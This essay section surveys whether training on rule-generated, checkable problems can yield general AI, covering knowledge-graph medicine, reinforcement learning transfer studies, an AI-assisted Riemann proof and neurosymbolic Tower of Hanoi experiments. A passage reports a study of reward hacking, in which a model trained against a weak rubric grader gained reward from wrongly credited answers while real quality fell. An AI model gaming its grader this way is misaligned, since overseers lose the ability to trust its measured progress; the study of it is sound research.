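The warm-up appears to do more than put the weights into a convenient range. When Jiang and colleagues shuffled the warmed-up weights within each layer, which keeps the same values but destroys their arrangement, accuracy dropped sharply. A warm-up on shuffled sequences, with the same symbols in random order, gave no benefit.

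The benefit also depends on which procedure the model learns and when. In *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity*, Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues (2026) trained models to track a stack before training them on language. A stack is a list in which the last item added is the first removed. If A and B go in, one item comes out and then C goes in, the stack holds A and C. On questions that require several facts, these models scored up to 3.9 points higher (out of 100) than models without the stack training. They improved on questions where each step depends on the previous answer, but not consistently on questions that only required combining or comparing separate facts. Models trained first on a queue, where the first item added is the first removed, did worse than models that started with language. The stack data had no benefit when it was used after language training.

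Training on richer rules may help more. Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026), in *Logic Before Language*, first trained a model on formal derivations generated from 247 patterns of inference, such as "if P then Q; P; therefore Q". After this warm-up and training on about 100 billion tokens of text, the model averaged 87.4% on 17 simple language tasks, compared with 77.3% for a model without the warm-up. Cheng and colleagues kept only tasks on which at least one warmed-up model reached 80%, which may make the method look better than it is. Still, the advantage persisted through training on 40 times as much text as warm-up data.

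These experiments are good evidence that a network can learn a procedure from meaningless symbols and use it on language. They all used small models, and the gains might shrink in models trained on thousands of times more text. Separate experiments test whether training on checkable problems improves large models at other kinds of work.

### What the rules leave out

The family generator can produce endless questions about cousins but none about what happens after someone moves house. If Dev lives with Ana and then moves to another town, the generator can't produce a question about who lives with Ana now, because its three rules don't cover where people live or the order of events. A larger family or a higher difficulty setting would not help.

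The programmer could add places, times and a rule that someone who moves to a new home no longer lives in the old one. The generator could then produce questions about who lives with Ana, but not about whether Dev's cat went too, whether Ana can manage the stairs alone, or how often Dev will visit. Each of these questions needs another rule, and someone has to know the answer before writing that rule. A simulator is a generator whose rules describe change, but it has the same limit because it can only show what its rules imply.

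Generated data therefore can't supply facts about the world that the rules and starting facts don't already imply. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the abstract data in their own method can't directly provide factual knowledge.

Data generated by symbolic rules can teach a model something new. The game-playing program AlphaZero, for example, reached superhuman strength by playing against itself, with no human games to learn from. Classical information theory can seem to rule this out, since running a fixed program cannot add meaningful information to what the program and its inputs already contain. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the classical measures assume a learner with unlimited computing power, who would see every consequence of the rules at once. Real learners have limited computing power, so they can gain from learning those consequences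 from data.

Finzi and colleagues use a quantity called epiplexity to measure how much structure a learner with limited computing power can extract from data. Among all models that run within a fixed computing budget, they choose the one with the smallest total when its own length is added to the length of the data after the model has compressed it. The length of that model is the data's epiplexity, and the length of the compressed data measures what still looks random. A good random-number program produces data with almost no epiplexity, because the learner can find no pattern in it. The Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die by a few simple rules, produces shapes that travel across the grid, and a learner can save a lot of computation by recognising them.

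Finzi and colleagues stress that high epiplexity does not guarantee that the structure will be useful for any particular task. It shows only how a model can learn a lot from data generated by a short list of rules. The rules of chess imply which openings are strong, but not whether a particular opponent gets nervous in the final round.

### Marcus's objection

The day after OpenAI first demonstrated o3 in December 2024, Marcus pointed out in *o3, AGI, the art of the demo, and what you can expect* that nearly everything in the demonstration involved mathematics, coding or a certain kind of IQ-style puzzle. These problems are "somewhat predictable", so a developer can create huge numbers of similar ones in advance. Marcus saw no evidence that o3 would work reliably on open-ended problems, for which a developer can't do this.

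This claim about o3 was partly a guess. OpenAI had not said what o3 was trained on, and leaving open-ended problems out of a demonstration doesn't prove that a system fails at them. The objection is more persuasive as a criticism of generating training data with rules, because whoever writes the generator must be able to describe the problems beforehand, and many of the problems people deal with at work don't come with a description.

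However, AlphaGeometry solved Olympiad problems that were absent from its 100 million examples, so "predictable" shouldn't be taken to mean easy or routine. Generation works in geometry because people can specify in advance what counts as a problem and a valid step, even when the solution surprises them. On this reading, the objection would be much weaker if people could write similar specifications for other fields.

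### Writing down the rules of other fields

Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026), in *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, agree with part of Marcus's diagnosis, arguing that language models reason deeply only in areas such as mathematics and coding, where rigorous formal structures already exist. They propose building such structures for medicine, law, engineering and other fields, and generating lessons from them. For each field, a small language model would train on these lessons and become what they call a domain-specific superintelligence, a system that surpasses people in that field alone. Another model would divide complex questions among the specialists and combine their answers. They think a large enough society of specialists could approach the breadth of general AI.

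The most common structure in the proposal is a knowledge graph, a network of facts in the form "aspirin – may treat – heart attack". An ontology adds categories and their relations, for example that a heart attack is a kind of heart disease. A program can follow several links to form a chain of reasoning and build a question from it. For example, diabetes can lead to kidney disease and kidney disease can cause anaemia, so the program can ask why a patient with diabetes has become anaemic.

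Building the graphs by hand for every field would be slow, so Belova and colleagues want to extract them from trusted documents with a system called GraphMERT, which records the sentence each fact came from. People must still supply a small starter graph, and the system cannot add new kinds of relation after training.

The main evidence comes from medicine, where experts had already built a large graph. Dedhia, Kansal and Jha (2025), in *Bottom-up Domain-specific Superintelligence*, generated 24,000 questions from chains of one to three links and trained a 32-billion-parameter model on them. They tested it on 3,675 new questions, some with chains of up to five links. The model beat o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two leading models of the time, in all 15 areas of medicine tested.

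That comparison favours the new model in two ways. The test questions came from the same graph and generator as the training questions, and the new model could take a majority vote over several attempts while the rival models had one attempt each. On four established medical tests, where the original model also had several attempts, the extra training made little difference. The score fell from 87.1% to 85.4% on MedQA, rose from 71.6% to 73.3% on MedMCQA, and rose by less than 1.5 points on the other two. The model had mainly improved at the kind of question its generator produces, which is roughly what we would expect if Marcus's objection is right.

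The generator is also less exact than AlphaGeometry's. The graph supplies only the chain of facts. One language model turns that chain into a patient case with four possible answers, and a second writes out the reasoning. The first model and a third then check the result. Errors can enter at each stage. In one published example, the chain leads from a rare lung disease to nitric oxide as a treatment, but the answer marked correct is sildenafil.

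A deeper difficulty is that medical facts don't chain together as reliably as geometric ones. A valid geometric proof is as certain after 200 steps as after two, but most medical links represent only a possible cause or treatment, so doubt grows with each link. Dedhia and colleagues limited their training questions to three links because longer chains often led to weak or meaningless connections.

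A follow-up, *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models* (2026), uses the chains to score a model's reasoning during reinforcement learning. Belova and colleagues report that a 14-billion-parameter model trained this way on chains of up to three links could handle chains of four and five links, and outperformed GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on the hardest questions. This is evidence that the model learned to combine facts rather than memorise chains, though again only within medicine. Dedhia and colleagues say the approach still needs testing in fields such as law and banking, which have no standard graph.

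Even a complete graph of this kind would mostly record lasting relations, such as which drugs treat which diseases. Belova and colleagues suggest adding time limits, causal graphs and descriptions of events, each with its own method of validation, to describe what happens after a particular event. For Dev's move, someone would have to write rules for how moving house affects the people left behind, then check them against what happens to real families.

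## Whether skill at checkable problems spreads to other domains

In medicine, rule-generated lessons mostly improved a model at the kind of question its generator produces. People who expect much wider gains from checkable problems put more weight on reinforcement learning and on larger models. Their argument has three steps:

1. Training can make a system extremely good at any task whose answers a program can check.
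2. People can find a way to check the other tasks that a general system must do, or the system will improve at them as a side effect of training on checkable ones.
3. Checkable tasks and rule-generated problems are therefore enough to produce general AI.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. The evidence for the first is strong. The second has to hold for most of what people do outside mathematics and programming, and the evidence for it is mixed.

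### How a score changes a model

In a common form of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes several answers to the same question and a program scores each one. The training then compares each score with the others in the group:

advantage = (score − group average) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely, without anyone having to show the model a solution. Suppose a model writes eight answers and gets two right, with a score of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6.

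If all eight answers to a problem get the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. A model that solves a problem with probability q gets eight identical scores with probability q⁸ + (1 − q)⁸. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, put this probability at 43% when q is 0.1 and 66% when q is 0.05. The model therefore learns nothing from a problem it never solves, however reliable the checker is.

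Developers can get around this by starting with easier problems from a rule-based generator or by giving partial credit. Mehta and colleagues score a programming task by the share of requested checks that the new code passes, so 3 out of 12 earns 0.25. The score drops to zero if the code breaks anything that worked before, which keeps the model from sacrificing old features to add new ones.

### The Riemann hypothesis

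Mathematics provides the best evidence for the first premise. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is about how regularly prime numbers occur. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) gives a simple version. Primes are about as common as they would be if each number x had a 1/ln(x) chance of being prime, and the error never grows much faster than the square root of the number counted up to. For example, this rule predicts about 130 more primes below one million than the actual 78,498, an error well below the square root of a million, 1,000. Counting further can't prove the hypothesis, because the hypothesis covers every number.

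Levent Alpöge, a mathematician employed by Anthropic, announced a proof on 20 November 2026. In a statement that Mowshowitz quotes, Alpöge says he chose to combine two ideas that already worked together in a simplified setting, and found the right place in number theory to try them. From there, he writes, Claude "far outpaced" him. For example, Claude proposed how long a chain of certain constructions had to be, a suggestion Alpöge expected to astonish other mathematicians. His timeline runs from a related OpenAI result on 6 October to a proof of a more general form of the hypothesis on 16 November.

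Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean code. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, thinks this is probably more Lean than people have ever written. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) appeared the next day and certified the result. Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, which experts had already vetted. Several separately written programs then checked the proof. Two of these programs have been proved, assuming set theory, never to accept an invalid proof.

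The certificate doesn't show how much of the work Claude did. Marcus believes that current AI could not have found the proof alone, and argues that a general intelligence would not have needed Alpöge's guidance. Alpöge's account supports Marcus on who set the direction. But other results needed much less help. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a *Quanta* report that most of the results in OpenAI's October release came from a single prompt. The first premise requires only very high ability, so it can still hold even though the hardest problem took a human and an AI working together.

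Aaronson notes that by the day of the announcement, nobody had needed to retract an AI result that came with a Lean certificate, while several results without one had failed. We would expect this if checking is a large part of why AI mathematics has become reliable.

Even in mathematics, a program such as Lean can confirm that a theorem is true, but not that it was worth proving or that the proof explains anything. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that mathematicians want proofs to contain ideas that people can grasp and pass on, which a formal proof nobody understands doesn't provide. The philosopher Toby Ord has seen very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematics.

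### What the proof implies for other fields

Eliezer Yudkowsky considers AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis a warning sign. Over three decades, people had named this proof in advance as the result to watch for. That leaves sceptics less room to argue, as they could when AI solved other famous problems, that it had solved only the ones that happened to suit it. Yudkowsky compares the proof to a company announcing a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%, which is below weapons grade, though the same process might enrich it further.

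Marcus compares it to the 1997 victory of IBM's chess computer Deep Blue over the world champion Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue turned out to have little use outside chess. He also doubts that mathlib, which hundreds or perhaps thousands of people built over several years, has much value for open-ended problems in biology, business or robotics.

Yudkowsky's point about selection is a good one within mathematics, but it doesn't show that success there will carry over, since mathematics may be the field that suits AI best. The Deep Blue comparison is weak for a different reason, which is that Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas Claude is a general language model that also writes software and answers questions about medicine. The comparison works better if it is about the method, which needs exact checking that takes little effort. The missing library may be a smaller obstacle than Marcus suggests,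 because Alpöge and Claude produced about eight times as much Lean code as mathlib contains. It is much harder to see what could check a business negotiation the way Lean's kernel checks a proof.

Williams describes a world in which AI solves the hardest mathematical problems but struggles to plan a wedding. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that such a world might not last long. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published a week before the Riemann proof, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away.

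One argument is that skill at checkable problems could spread to other domains through AI research, even if mathematical skill doesn't transfer directly to tasks like planning a wedding. Mathematicians want to understand their subject as well as settle conjectures, but an AI company mostly wants to know whether a new training recipe produces a better model, which it can measure. An AI that was very good at finding such recipes could help build successors with the abilities it lacks.

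Patel still agrees with the sceptics about today's models. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel says these models lack basic learning abilities, which limits their productivity, and rejects the idea that a system like GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work.

### Transfer between kinds of problem

Direct transfer is easier to test. One question is whether formal checks can help with problems written in ordinary language. *Pushing the Boundaries of Natural Reasoning* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Alice scored higher than Bob, Charlie scored lower than Alice, and Diana scored higher than Charlie. These facts don't determine whether Bob or Diana did better. If Alice scored 10, Bob 8 and Charlie 3, Diana could have scored 5 or 9. In the example, a model that reasons only in words concludes that Diana did better than Bob. A logic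 engine can find both possibilities and report that the conclusion doesn't follow.

Cao and colleagues trained models with 7 billion and 14 billion parameters to write formal versions of their reasoning as they worked, run them, and use the results to correct themselves. On six tests of logic, mathematics and general reasoning, the smaller model averaged 51.9% and the larger one 58.6%. The main comparison models, which reason in ordinary language, averaged 47.0% and 51.3%. The paper's summary reports these differences of 4.9 and 7.3 points as relative gains of 10.4% and 14.2%. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the same data without the formal checks reached 37.0%.

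The new models trailed on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, by 3.5 points at the smaller size and 2 points at the larger. Cao and colleagues suspect faults in the test. Another possible reason is that many of its questions depend on scientific facts, which a logic engine can't supply. The training questions came from several fields, but every test question had a known answer. The experiment therefore shows that formal checks improve reasoning on checkable questions, but not whether they improve it on questions that can't be checked.

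Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, ran a cleaner test of transfer by training only on mathematics. They first examined more than 20 existing models and found that, for most of those that did well in mathematics, the gains had not transferred to other fields. They then trained two versions of one 14-billion-parameter model, one by imitating worked solutions from a larger model and the other by reinforcement learning, with a reward for the right final answer. The table gives average scores on groups of four tests.

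| Tests | Before training | After imitating solutions | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning, such as science, programming and planning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Other tasks, such as conversation and following instructions | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

(The paper prints 60.0 for reinforcement learning on other reasoning, but the four scores behind it average 51.0.)

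Reinforcement learning on mathematics alone improved scores on all three groups of tasks, while imitation more than halved the scores on the tasks least like mathematics. This is good evidence that some transfer happens and that the training method matters, but the averages probably overstate the transfer. About two-thirds of the gain in other reasoning came from one planning test, where the score rose from 10.7 to 65.4. That may be partly because the original model often failed to give its answers in the expected form.

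*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) shows how much learning an answer format can raise a test score. A model scored 13% on a standard mathematics test before training, largely because it ignored the required format. Imitation training taught it the format and raised its score to 55%. Reinforcement learning then added 10 points, which are better evidence of improved reasoning.

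Skill at mathematics also seems to transfer unusually well to other fields. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) compares training on mathematics, programming, database queries and general reasoning. It reports proven limits on accuracy, which can differ from measured scores. Training on mathematics improved the limit for every other field, by as much as 25.9 points for general reasoning. Training on the other fields did little to improve the limit for mathematics or made it slightly worse.

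Much of what people ask for has no right answer, unlike general reasoning questions. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of task. They trained one copy of a 4-billion-parameter model on 5,000 mathematics problems, with a program checking the answers. They trained another on 5,000 open-ended requests, with scores from a reward model, a neural network trained on human preferences to rate answers.

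On a standard mathematics test, the original model scored 71.6%, the mathematics-trained copy 79.8% and the conversation-trained copy 79.2%. Both copies also improved greatly at programming, by similar amounts, although neither had trained mainly on programs. They differed more in open-ended conversation, where the original won 4.3% of comparisons against a fixed reference model, the mathematics-trained copy 29.9% and the conversation-trained copy 61.2%.

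Training on checkable problems improved conversation a good deal, but more of it made no further difference. A model trained on 46 times as many checkable questions, drawn from many subjects, won 30.3% of its comparisons. A language model judged these comparisons, and it may favor some of the same kinds of answers as the reward model. But the gap remained on a second test that discounted long answers and heavy formatting.

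### Habits and knowledge

Training on checkable problems can transfer a habit to other domains, such as rechecking earlier steps, without transferring any knowledge. For example, a model that learns to recheck its algebra may also recheck the sums in a tax return, but this won't give it a tax rate it never learned.

Huan and colleagues found signs of such a habit in the words that their training had made more likely. Reinforcement learning mainly affected words that organise an argument, such as "But" and "So". Imitation affected many more words, including some unrelated to the problem. This fits the scores in the table, since a model that changes less loses less of what it could already do.

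Mehta and colleagues saw something similar in programming. They trained Kimi K2.7 Code, an open model with a trillion parameters, on 1,700 tasks and tested it on six other sets of programming tasks. Its score rose on all six. On a set that involved adding new features to existing software, its score rose from 31.0% to 43.4%, and on 20 projects that can take hours, it succeeded at five, up from one. The original model had usually come close. Half of its failed attempts at the new features passed at least 86% of the required tests. The trained model was less likely than the original to forget a requirement or test only the cases that its code already handled. Mehta and colleagues conclude that it had learned "a way of finishing work" rather than new knowledge of the field.

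Their company, Surge AI, built the training tasks, and both training and testing involved programming. An earlier experiment by the same group is more relevant to general AI. The group trained a model on long office tasks that involved no software engineering, and the model's score on a test of software repairs rose from 20.5% to 26.3%. Good working habits appear to carry over between jobs, though the gain here was modest.

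If training mostly improves habits, it may give a model few new abilities. Yue and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by giving models many attempts at each problem. The trained models did better with one attempt, but with enough attempts the original models caught up and often solved more problems. The original models could already produce the trained models' solutions, but did so less often. Six popular training algorithms gave similar results. Imitating a stronger model, by contrast, could introduce new patterns of reasoning.

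Yin and colleagues' results partly support this. Training on conversation improved mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did, even though the conversation training never checked whether an answer was right. The original model probably had much of the skill already, and the reward model may also have learned to recognise sound reasoning. But the trained models outperformed the original at every number of attempts up to 32, which is some evidence against the stronger claim that training only increases how often a model produces solutions it could already reach.

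The distinction also matters less for long tasks. Suppose a proof has 100 steps, all of which must be right. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete the proof about once in 38,000 attempts. At 99% per step, it will succeed more than a third of the time. The model could already do the individual steps, but it can now complete a proof that it almost never could before. Drawing out existing ability in this way could make a system much better at mathematics.

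Skill at checkable problems helps less where the system lacks the relevant knowledge. *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining* (Han et al., 2025) tested language models on simple algorithmic tasks in obscure programming languages. The models often failed, though they could do such tasks in familiar languages, and the paper concluded that their reasoning was tied to their training data. Those models are now old, so their scores are a poor guide to current ones. The paper's proposed remedy is still relevant to the argument for sufficiency. It would teach reasoning from the start through reinforcement learning on synthetic tasks and keep knowledge in a separate memory. Even if that worked, the system would still need a source of knowledge to fill the memory.

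### Graders for tasks that no program can check

The second premise doesn't depend on transfer alone. Developers can also train directly on open-ended tasks if they have a learned grader, a neural network that scores answers. One kind, a reward model, gives the whole answer a single score. Another is a language model that checks whether the answer meets each criterion in a rubric written for that question.

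For example, a rubric for a question about chest pain might give 5 points for advising emergency care, 3 for naming two warning signs, and −2 for recommending a dose of a prescription drug. An answer that advises emergency care, names only one warning sign and recommends no drug earns 5 points for the advice and 2 for avoiding the mistake. That is 7 out of a possible 10 points, so the reward is 0.7.

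The model that grades answers still has to interpret the rubric, so the task is less checkable than it looks. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions, once with a weak grader and once with a strong one. At regular intervals, they used three leading models to check whether the answers met the criteria that the grader had just started to credit. They counted a credit as wrong only if all three rejected it.

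With the weak grader, the share of wrong credits rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. The reward also kept rising, so a developer watching only the reward would have thought training was going well. On a separate medical test, the model's score peaked partway through training and had lost a quarter of its gain by the end. With the strong grader, the share of wrong credits stayed between 15% and 28% and did not increase.

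Both graders made the same kinds of mistake, but the weak grader made them about seven times as often. They gave full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, such as naming one warning sign instead of two. They also credited claims that the answer implied but never stated, and accepted answers that were on the right topic but missed the specific point.

A stronger judge doesn't make up for an incomplete rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues found that strong judges given the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original. The trained model's answers had become more complete, which the rubrics rewarded, but also less accurate, less concise and less relevant. This resembles the sorting program that meets its specification by returning an empty list, except that nobody can write a complete specification of good medical advice.

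*Judging the Judges* (2026) kept the rubric fixed and found that changing the grader produced a meaningfully different model. Learned graders can improve open-ended work, as the conversation experiment showed, but they are a much weaker basis for the second premise than a proof checker would be. The harder a model trains against them, the more it can gain from their mistakes.

### Research that is hard to check

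Scientific research is a good place to look for the limits of transfer because it combines tasks that a program can check with tasks that it can't. *TheoPhysEval* (2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished, research-level calculations in theoretical physics. The best agent used GPT-6 Astra and could search the literature and write programs. It got 98% of the final answers right, at an average cost of under $3 per problem. But physicists had chosen the problems to be well defined and have verifiable answers. *TheoPhysEval* also discusses why agents that calculate so well have not yet led any breakthroughs in theoretical physics.

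Scores are lower when a problem requires more judgement about the physics. *PHYRD* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) changed the conditions of published theories and asked models to work out the consequences. Without tools, five models solved between 19% and 74% of these problems. Tools helped four of them complete more, but conceptual errors and missing arguments remained. The best score is high enough that the gap could be temporary.

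Choosing what to work on may stay hard for longer, because no program can test in advance whether a question will matter. Patel accepts Ord's point that AI has shown little sign of asking powerful questions, but replies that it solved the Navier-Stokes problem without that ability.

Patel expects AI research to need it even less. Patel thinks deep learning has advanced without much new theory, and that a persistent system that can connect ideas from neighbouring fields could still make a lot of easy progress. For example, the AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks people could have invented the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, two years earlier.

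Testing a training method is harder than checking a proof. An experiment can show whether the method works, but each one takes time and money, while a proof checker can reject thousands of bad guesses quickly and cheaply. Success in mathematics therefore doesn't guarantee similar success in every field where people can test their ideas.

Patel cites contrary evidence from the independent evaluator METR, which found in November 2026 that Anthropic was progressing on well-scoped tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that its use of AI in research probably caused most of the acceleration. If this speedup leads to general AI, checkable problems will have been an important part of the route. That would not show that they are enough on their own, because the researchers, human or AI, might succeed by adding something else, such as a world model.

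## Whether general AI needs symbolic components at all

Training on checkable problems may not be enough to produce general AI, but a general system could still need symbolic components. Gary Marcus has argued for decades that it does. His case, which he restated in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, comes down to four premises:

1. Neural networks do well on cases that resemble their training examples and are unreliable on cases that don't.
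2. A program that applies exact rules to variables works equally well on familiar and unfamiliar cases.
3. A general system must handle unfamiliar cases reliably.
4. Only exact rules over variables make this possible.

If all four are true, a general system needs symbols. It also needs neural networks, because symbolic systems are poor at learning.

The small network that learned to copy only even numbers illustrates the first premise. Marcus thinks networks also lack a dependable way to represent structure, such as the difference between "horse rides astronaut" and "astronaut rides horse". He thinks they also lack a way to keep individuals separate from kinds. In 2001 he predicted that networks with this flaw would overgeneralise, for example by crediting one novelist with a prize that similar novelists have won. He attributes the false statements that language models still make to this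 problem.

The second premise is true of how a program follows a rule, but not of whether the rule fits the case. In a *Nature* article that Scientific American republished, the roboticist Leslie Kaelbling points out that symbolic databases lose accuracy on subjects with many exceptions. A program with the rule "people love their children" will apply it unchanged to a parent who doesn't.

The fourth premise is the hardest to support. Belle and Marcus (2026), in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, point out that logical reasoning must give the same result when names or symbols change, and that language models often have difficulty with this. They infer that a separate logical solver is unavoidable. That follows only if no better network, training method or way of using a network would solve the problem.

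### The Tower of Hanoi

Much of the evidence comes from the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks in order of size, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 7 for three disks, 255 for eight and just over a million for twenty. The same short procedure solves every size, so the puzzle is a good test of whether a system follows a rule or only copies familiar examples.

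*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), a study from Apple, tested reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, on puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi. The models had to list every move and could not run code. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, but the models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight. They failed at about the same size even when the prompt contained a procedure for solving the puzzle.

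Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the study had tested whether models would write out long lists more than whether they could reason. One model had written that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". Lawsen also found that some versions of another puzzle, River Crossing, had no solution. When Lawsen asked for a program that would solve the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, several models wrote a correct one, though there were few trials. Marcus dismisses this reply as an error-ridden joke that an AI wrote. Claude did write most of it, but the impossible puzzles were a mistake in the study, and Shojaee and colleagues removed them.

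The objection about length is weaker. By Lawsen's own estimate, a move takes about ten tokens, so the 255-move solution for eight disks needs roughly 2,550 tokens, and the models could write up to 64,000. Shojaee and colleagues found that the first wrong move came at around move 40. If the length of the list were the problem, the model would have stopped early rather than made a wrong move.

The blogger Sean Goedecke was not surprised that giving the models the procedure made no difference, because they already knew it from seeing it repeatedly in training data. Shojaee and colleagues did the same with Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle about swapping two rows of counters, and again saw no improvement. It seems the models often knew what to do but could not do it accurately for long enough.

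In *Thinking Isn't an Illusion*, Song, Yue and Zhang (2025) tested writing a program separately from executing it. They gave four models five attempts at each size of a disk puzzle. With nine disks, every model failed every time when it listed the moves itself, and also failed when it wrote a program and worked through it in text. Exact execution by a Python interpreter fixed this, and all four models then succeeded every time, up to the largest size tested, 13 disks.

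Python did not help any of the models with Checker Jumping, however, even with only three counters on each side. (Song and colleagues also report that one model solved River Crossing at sizes that have no solution, apparently with the same boat, so something went wrong in that part of the experiment.) Marcus accepts that the code comes from a network that depends on similar training examples, and that it can be badly flawed on unfamiliar problems. This is a serious problem for his argument, because an interpreter runs whatever program it is given, right or wrong. It removes errors in following a procedure, but the network still has to find the procedure, which is the hardest part of an unfamiliar problem.

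Not every exact tool helps. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning* tested whether models failed at the Tower of Hanoi because they lost track of the disks.

*Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) describes an experiment in which a model made one move at a time through a program that then showed it the new position. This did not delay the collapse in the model's performance.

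Another experiment achieved near-perfect accuracy without any exact solver. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, split the puzzle with 20 disks into 1,048,575 single moves. For each move, they asked a language model for the move and the resulting position, and repeated the request until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If the model is right with probability p and there is only one competing wrong answer, the right answer wins with probability

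pᵏ ÷ (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

A model that is right 99% of the time would normally make a mistake within about a hundred moves. With a lead of four votes, the formula gives one mistake in about 96 million moves, which means about a 99% chance of completing the whole puzzle. The real system used fairly small models and completed the puzzle without an error.

An ordinary program counted the votes but did not check the moves against the rules of the puzzle. The result is therefore evidence against the fourth premise, because repetition and voting can also make a network extremely reliable. However, people had split the task into steps in advance, and voting works only if the model gives the right answer more often than any wrong one. On an unfamiliar problem, the most common answer may be wrong.

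### Grok 4, robots and Claude Code

Marcus also cites a chart that Elon Musk's company xAI showed at the launch of its model Grok 4 in July 2025. It plotted scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very difficult questions. Without tools, the scores rose more and more slowly as xAI added computing power. With tools, they were much higher. But Grok 4's tools included web search as well as a code interpreter, and a search engine helps mainly by supplying facts. The chart is therefore good evidence that tools help, but much weaker evidence that exact rules were the reason the scores were higher.

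Using tools can also make a model's reasoning worse. *From Proof to Program* (2025) found that tools raised the accuracy of models' final answers by up to 19.3 percentage points, but the models often relied on them too heavily and reasoned less coherently the more they used tools.

A 2026 robotics experiment, which Marcus describes in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, tests the claim more directly. Timothy Duggan, Pierrick Lorang, Hong Lu and Matthias Scheutz at Tufts University tested two vision-language-action models, networks that turn camera images and an instruction into a robot's movements, on a Tower of Hanoi made of blocks. They compared these models with a hybrid in which a neural network recognised patterns and a symbolic planner chose the moves.

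*Few-Shot Neuro-Symbolic Imitation Learning for Long-Horizon Planning and Acting* (2025) gives an example of a rule such a planner can use. Object B can move from C to A if nothing is on A or B and A is larger than B. Afterwards, B is on A and C is clear. The letters stand for any objects, so the same rule applies whether there are three blocks or four.

The Tufts hybrid succeeded 95% of the time with three blocks, while the better of the two networks succeeded 34% of the time. With four blocks, which none of the systems had seen, the hybrid succeeded 78% of the time and both networks failed every time. The hybrid also used nearly a hundred times less energy.

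The result with three blocks is impressive, but the score of zero with four is weaker evidence than it seems, because the shortest solution grows from 7 moves to 15. If each move kept the same chance of success, a system that solved the three-block task 34% of the time would solve the four-block task only about 10% of the time, even if the fourth block caused no other difficulty. The same calculation predicts about 90% for the hybrid, which scored lower, so its moves became somewhat less reliable too. Marcus notes that the hybrid's designers built it for this task, and that a general system would have to work out what each new task needs.

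Other experiments with robots and simulated homes also favour hybrids. In *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026), a vision-language model looks for the few facts that matter to a household task and writes them as a formal planning problem, which a symbolic planner solves. The system completed between 94.5% and 99.5% of tasks in VirtualHome, a simulated home, far more than models that acted directly on visual input. Hybrids can save much less energy than the one at Tufts did. *SkipVLA* (2026) added classical planning to two robot models and cut their energy use by an average of 52% in one and 29% in the other.

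However, a network's low score on long tasks may only mean that it needs better training. *PRICE the Action Chunks* (2026) used reinforcement learning to raise a vision-language-action model's success on a set of long tasks from 17.3% to 97.6%. This suggests that a score like 34% isn't necessarily close to the limit of what these networks can do. It doesn't show that such a model could handle an unseen fourth block, because the tasks were not the Tower of Hanoi.

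Marcus's other example, in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, is Claude Code, Anthropic's commercial programming agent. One file in its leaked source code has 3,167 lines and, by his account, consists largely of "if this, then that" rules, with 486 branch points nested up to 12 levels deep. He concludes that Claude Code is better because it is neurosymbolic, not because Anthropic made its model larger.

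The leak shows that Claude Code contains a lot of ordinary code, but not how much that code contributes to its performance. To find out, someone would have to run the same model in a much simpler program, and a weaker model in the full program. The number of branches doesn't measure this, because large programs usually have many branches, with or without AI.

### What counts as neurosymbolic

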